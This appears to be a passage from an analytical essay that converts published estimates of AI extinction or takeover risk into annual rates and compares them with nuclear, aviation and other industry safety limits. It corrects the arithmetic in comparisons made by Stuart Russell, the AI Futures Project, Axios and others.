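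A refusal to give a number doesn't show whether the implied estimate of risk is high or low. In a newspaper poll of 50 Nordic researchers, reported in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, some gave a 60–80% chance of extinction or a similarly lasting loss of control before 2050. Others called the risk low, and a third group thought too little was known to say. A government that agreed with the third group would still have to decide whether to allow the next training run.

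When there is no credible estimate of a risk, what a regulator should do depends on who has the burden of proof. A British nuclear operator has to show that its risks are acceptable, so the lack of an estimate counts against the operator. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want restrictions, so for them the lack of an estimate counts against restricting. They recommend policies that would help whether the risk is high or low, which avoids the problem when such policies exist. But a decision about whether to permit a particular system may have no such option.

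### How to report the result

Jackson and colleagues describe a risk assessment method for AI that gives bands instead of single figures and records the assumptions behind them. A converted p(doom) needs at least as much care. For the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, a report could read:

The median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. If the danger is the same every year, the median is about 0.04% a year and the range is 0.003% to 0.16%. The whole range is above ONR's objective of one in a million (0.0001%), but includes ONR's level of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%).

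The report should then give the value at which each assumption would change the verdict. The table does this for the median and ONR's level, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value used | The risk falls below ONR's level if |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction | 3% | It is under about 0.8% |
| Period | 78 years | The 3% covers more than about 305 years |
| Weight on the forecast, with no danger otherwise | 100% | It is under about 26% |
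| Limit | 1 in 10,000 per year | The limit is looser than about 1 in 2,600 per year |
| This year's danger | Equal to the average | It is under about a quarter of the average |

The last row applies only to the present year, since a total of 3% is over the level's budget for 78 years.

Readers who reject the 3% can compare their own probability with these values. The superforecasters' 0.38%, for example, is below 0.8%, so someone who agrees with it would reach a different conclusion. Far fewer readers would do so for ONR's objective, because the probability would have to be under about 0.008%, nearly 400 times lower than the experts' median.

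## Published comparisons checked and recalculated

When somebody compares AI with a nuclear plant or an aircraft, the ratio can be wrong even though the conclusion is right. A reader has to check the arithmetic first, and then whether the corrected figure still supports the claim. (Worked figures without a named source are again illustrative arithmetic.)

### Stuart Russell on nuclear meltdowns

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, starts from the risk of a nuclear meltdown. Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, quotes his reasoning from an interview in late 2025. If one in ten million per year is acceptable for a meltdown, Russell says, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous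 to allow". (The interview circulates as a blog repost that doesn't name the original outlet, so anyone quoting it should check the wording against the original.)

The meltdown limit is annual, and the extinction limit presumably is too, but the AI estimate has no period. Just before the quotation, the article lists estimates of 25% from Dario Amodei, 10% from Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and 20% from Elon Musk, none with a stated period. Russell doesn't say which he used. His ratios imply a risk of 0.1% a year, since 100,000 times one in 100 million and a million times one in a billion both equal 0.1%. A 10% chance over a century works out to almost exactly the same annual rate.

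| Estimate | Ratio to Russell's limits if over 10 years | Ratio if over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million to 10 million | 105,000 to 1.05 million |
| 20% | 2.2 million to 22 million | 220,000 to 2.2 million |
| 25% | 2.8 million to 28 million | 290,000 to 2.9 million |

These ratios use annual probabilities. With hazard rates, 25% over a decade gives 2.9 million to 29 million.

Russell may not have had a century in mind. He has given both one in a million and one in ten million as the acceptable yearly risk of a meltdown, and dividing 10% by these limits also gives 100,000 and a million. If that is how he got his answer, he compared a probability with no time period to an annual limit, and used the limit for a meltdown instead of the one for extinction. The first mistake would have overstated how far AI risk exceeds the limit and the second would have understated it, so over a century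 they roughly cancel.

Russell gave a version with a much higher ratio in Munich. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell said people accept a one in a million annual risk of a meltdown and might accept a one in 100 million risk of extinction, while some chief executives acknowledge a risk closer to one in ten. That would put AI "off by a factor of 10m". This factor is correct only if the 10% is the risk in a single year or the one in 100 million is a limit on the total risk. The first is implausible, because at 10% a year humanity would have only a 35% chance of surviving a decade. The second doesn't fit well with the meltdown example, which uses an annual risk. If the limit is annual, the ratio is about a million for 10% over a decade and 105,000 for 10% over a century, so the Munich figure is between 10 and 95 times too high. Koch was reporting a talk, so the mistake may not be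 Russell's.

The event to which the probability applies also changes between versions. In *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, Russell says that Amodei estimates "up to a 25% risk of extinction". "Up to" is accurate because Amodei's 25% covered other outcomes besides extinction. The summary published with the transcript omits "up to" and so presents a maximum as an estimate.

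The chief executives' figures may also be conditional. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), Russell describes them as a 10%, 20%, 25% or 50% chance of extinction if the companies achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that at least equals people in every dimension. His gut feeling is that the necessary breakthroughs have a 25% chance of arriving before the investment bubble bursts. Multiplying the executives' figures by this 25% gives a 2.5% to 12.5% chance of extinction from AGI built before the bubble bursts.

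That correction matters for the next few years but much less over a century. Russell expects somebody to build AGI eventually even if the bubble bursts. On The Diary Of A CEO, he called its arrival in the coming decades "virtually certain" unless something like a nuclear war intervenes or people refrain from building it. Over a long enough period, his risk conditional on AGI is therefore nearly the same as his overall risk.

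Russell's nuclear figure of one in ten million per year is also open to question. It is a thousand times stricter than the American limit on core damage, which applies to each reactor. If Russell also meant each reactor, and the world has roughly 400, he would be accepting about a 1 in 25,000 chance per year of a meltdown somewhere. An extinction limit 10 to 100 times stricter than that would be 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 2.5 million per year. A 10% risk over a century would be about 260 to 2,600 times that limit.

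These corrections change Russell's ratio but not his conclusion. Even the 2022 superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is, as an annual rate, 4,900 to 49,000 times his limits, and 12 to 120 times the looser ones derived from 400 reactors. Rejecting the conclusion requires rejecting his limits, which is possible because he doesn't derive the step from a meltdown to extinction. But lowering the limit in proportion to the number of deaths would make it far stricter than his, since extending even ONR's more lenient target for large accidents to eight billion deaths gave about 1 in 8 trillion per year.

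He also told Handelsblatt, in a discussion of regulation, that the acceptable level of extinction risk would presumably be zero. Any estimate above zero exceeds that limit, and no ratio to zero can be calculated, so converting p(doom) to a rate would serve no purpose.

He also told the podcast that the companies are accepting probabilities of extinction "worse than playing Russian roulette". One pull of the trigger, with one bullet in six chambers, carries a 16.7% risk. If developing AGI is also a single gamble, the probabilities can be compared without conversion, whatever the period. The claim is then true of 20% and 25%, but not of 10%.

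### The AI Futures Project on aviation

The AI Futures Project compares its proposed cap, a 1% risk of AI takeover per company per month, with aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, and calls the cap "enormously high" in one sense. It doesn't calculate a ratio, but dividing the first figure by the second gives 10 million.

A month has about 730 hours, so an aircraft that flew for all of them at the aviation limit would have a risk of 0.73 in a million. The 1% cap is about 13,700 times higher. Most of the apparent gap came from comparing a monthly risk with an hourly one.

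The remaining ratio compares different things. Aviation's limit appears to cover one type of failure, so for an aircraft with 100 such types, all at the limit, the ratio falls to 137. The ratio also compares a company with a single aircraft, but a manufacturer may have a thousand aircraft in service. If each flies 250 hours a month, the fleet flies 250,000 hours, and its chance of losing an aircraft to one of those 100 failure types is about 2.5% a month. On frequency alone, the manufacturer would be allowed more risk than the AI company.

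The AI cap can therefore be called high only because of how bad a takeover would be. If each aircraft carries 200 people, the fleet's 2.5% comes to about five expected deaths a month. If a takeover killed everyone, the AI cap would allow 80 million expected deaths per company per month, 16 million times as many. The project describes a takeover as permanent disempowerment and possible extinction, so the number of deaths could be lower. The project would prefer regulators to set several limits, for harms ranging from catastrophe to extinction, which would make comparisons like this one easier.

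The two limits also have different purposes. Aviation's limit is supposed to be a level of risk that society will accept. The project suggests setting the AI cap at the risk that American regulation could achieve if China didn't regulate adequately, and relaxing it if China accelerated. A limit chosen because it is achievable may be far above what anyone would find acceptable, so meeting it doesn't show that a company's product is safe.

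A limit on individual risk is a better test, because everybody is exposed to every AI company. Three companies at the cap would together pose a takeover risk of about 30% a year. If only one takeover in ten killed everyone, each person's risk of death would still be about 3% a year, 300 times ONR's level of 1 in 10,000. "Enormously high" is a fair description of the risk, but the aviation figure is a poor way to show it.

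### Axios on the next generation of aircraft

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* uses an analogy to explain estimates such as Evan Hubinger's. In it, Boeing's head of safety tells the reader, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe.

Both sides of the analogy use a 10% risk, but a passenger who hears that figure before takeoff is likely to apply it to the flight. A 10% risk over ten years is 1.2 in a million per hour, or about 1 in 420,000 for a two-hour flight. A 10% risk for the flight itself is about 40,000 times as high.

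Taken literally, the analogy can also understate the risk. Suppose the next generation consists of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, for a total of 75 million hours. If "catastrophe" means at least one crash, a 10% chance over that many hours is about 1.4 in a billion per hour, close to aviation's limit for a single type of failure. A fleet with only a 10% chance of ever having a crash would be very safe. The analogy works only if the catastrophe kills everyone who flies.

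On that reading, Axios's point that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk still holds. If an aircraft carried all of humanity for ten years at Hubinger's minimum, its risk would be about 1,200 times the aviation limit for one type of failure and about 12 times the limit for 100 types combined. Russell's aircraft analogy, which Whitworth also reports, fits the exposure better because the whole world boards a plane that takes off and never lands.

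The article also quotes Paul Christiano, who expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment". This is compatible with Hubinger's 10%, though it sounds more alarming, because it applies only if somebody builds superintelligence and alignment doesn't improve first.

### Limits from many industries on one scale

The LessWrong post that supplied the earlier American limits compares limits from many industries in log odds, the base-10 logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. For small probabilities this is almost the same as the logarithm of p, so one in a million scores about −6 and one in a billion about −9. The post argues that many people are too comfortable with probabilities of extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives.

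The scale makes very small probabilities easy to read, but log odds don't include a unit of exposure. The post labels its units and converts the lifetime target for bridges to a yearly figure. However, a reader who compares only the scores will be comparing risks per hour with risks per launch and per lifetime. The table converts four of the scores to yearly figures, assuming a person who is always in the air, 50 launches a year at one site, a 75-year bridge and a 70-year life.

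| Limit | Score as published | Score per year |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, one type of catastrophic failure, per flight-hour | −9 | −5.1 |
| Rocket launch, most endangered person, per launch | −6 | −4.3 |
| Air pollution, general public, per lifetime | −6 | −7.8 |
| Bridge failure, over 75 years | −3.6 | −5.5 |

As published, the aviation limit looks a thousand times stricter than the pollution limit. When the limits are converted to annual rates, the pollution limit is about 600 times stricter, and the bridge target moves from the most lenient of the four to the second strictest. The corrected order still depends on how much a person uses the product, since someone who flies only 100 hours a year would face an annual risk of 10⁻⁷ at the aviation limit.

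The post also lists, at −6.5, the five-sigma standard that particle physicists use to decide when to announce a discovery. This is the chance that random noise would produce a signal of at least five sigma. Such a signal would harm nobody, so the standard isn't a limit on risk in any unit.

Estimates of p(doom) need the same conversion to a yearly rate before they go on the scale. Hubinger's 10% scores about −1 as published and −2 per year, which is still about 200 times the most lenient yearly limit in the table. The superforecasters' 0.38% falls from −2.4 to −4.3, level with the launch limit. The post's argument still holds for high estimates of extinction risk, but whether it holds for the superforecasters' estimate depends on which industry's limit the reader chooses.

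### An estimate for 2100 applied to an 18-month takeoff

The period can also change when researchers reuse an estimate in a model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing through an 18-month takeoff. The main version uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe. The lower case uses Samotsvety's estimate of a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

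Gan applies Samotsvety's 25% estimate, which covers about 78 years, to a takeoff lasting 1.5 years. This raises the annual probability from 0.37% to 17.5% and the average hazard rate 52-fold. Gan's reason for keeping the 25% is that the model assumes a full-speed takeoff happens, while Samotsvety's figure also covers futures in which it doesn't. The probability given a full-speed takeoff should therefore be higher than 25%, which makes 25% a "cautious lower case".

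Whether this is right depends on two quantities that Samotsvety's figure doesn't contain. Let f be the chance that a full-speed takeoff happens by 2100, and let s be the share of the 25% that comes from takeovers during such a takeoff. Then:

chance of takeover during a full-speed takeoff, if one happens = 25% × s/f

If f is 40% and s is 80%, the answer is 50%, and Gan's lower case is cautious. If f is 80% and s is 40%, which could happen if AI takes over years after the takeoff ends, the answer is 12.5%. So 25% is a lower bound only if s is at least as large as f.

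This follows from Gan's assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff does, provided that a full-speed takeoff is at least as dangerous as the alternatives. Samotsvety's forecasters may not have shared that assumption. Using 25% is therefore reasonable within the model, but the figure isn't an independent forecast for those 18 months.

The choice affects one of the paper's main results. In the model, companies race partly to win a commercial prize and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. A shared rule on how much computing power goes to capability research would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6% in the main version, and from 25% to about 4% in the lower case. Racing is much more dangerous than coordination in both cases.

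The explanation for the race is less secure, because the share of the difference attributed to the prize depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the prize first attributes 91% of the difference to it in the main version and 69% in the lower case. Averaging the two orders gives 65% and 44%, which makes the prize the larger cause in the main version but the smaller one in the lower case.

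Gan's method of fitting the model fails below about 11.8%, because no value for the prize's sensitivity to speed makes companies race as fast as the paper assumes. Alongside Samotsvety's estimate, Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose medians, 5% to 10%, are below that limit. These medians don't refute the model, because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff, but they could not replace the 25% without changing the model.

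### Common errors and their sizes

Errors in a comparison can multiply or cancel. Treating a 10% risk over a century as an annual risk overstates the annual risk by a factor of 95. Using ONR's level for one person's death instead of its stricter level for large accidents then lowers the ratio of risk to threshold by a factor of ten. With both errors, the ratio is 9.5 times too high. Correcting only the second would make it 95 times too high.

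In the table, "overstates" means that the error makes AI look further above a limit than it is, and "understates" means the opposite.

| Error | Direction | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a cumulative probability as annual | Overstates | 9.5 times for 10% over a decade, 95 times over a century |
| Reading an estimate that assumes AGI as unconditional | Overstates | 4 times if AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in the period |
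| Discounting an unconditional estimate for the chance that AGI arrives | Understates | 2.5 times if that chance is 40% |
| Reading an estimate that assumes slow AI progress as unconditional | Understates | Up to 5 times for the 2026 expert panel's forecast to 2100 |
| Comparing a whole industry's risk with a limit for one facility | Overstates | The number of facilities, such as 3 AI companies or 400 reactors |
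| Comparing one company's risk with a limit for the whole industry | Understates | 3 times for three equally dangerous companies |
| Reading a limit per hour as a limit per year | Overstates | About 8,800 times |
| Comparing a monthly AI risk with an annual limit | Understates | About 12 times |
| Using a limit on individual risk where a limit on societal risk applies | Understates | 10 times between ONR's two levels; 800 million times if the limit falls in proportion to deaths |
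| Counting every bad outcome as mass death | Overstates | 2.3 times for Christiano's two estimates |
| Using an average rate when the danger is concentrated | Understates | 4.5 times if three quarters of the risk falls in a sixth of the period |
| Reporting "more than 10%" as "10%" | Understates | Unknown, because the forecaster gave no upper figure |
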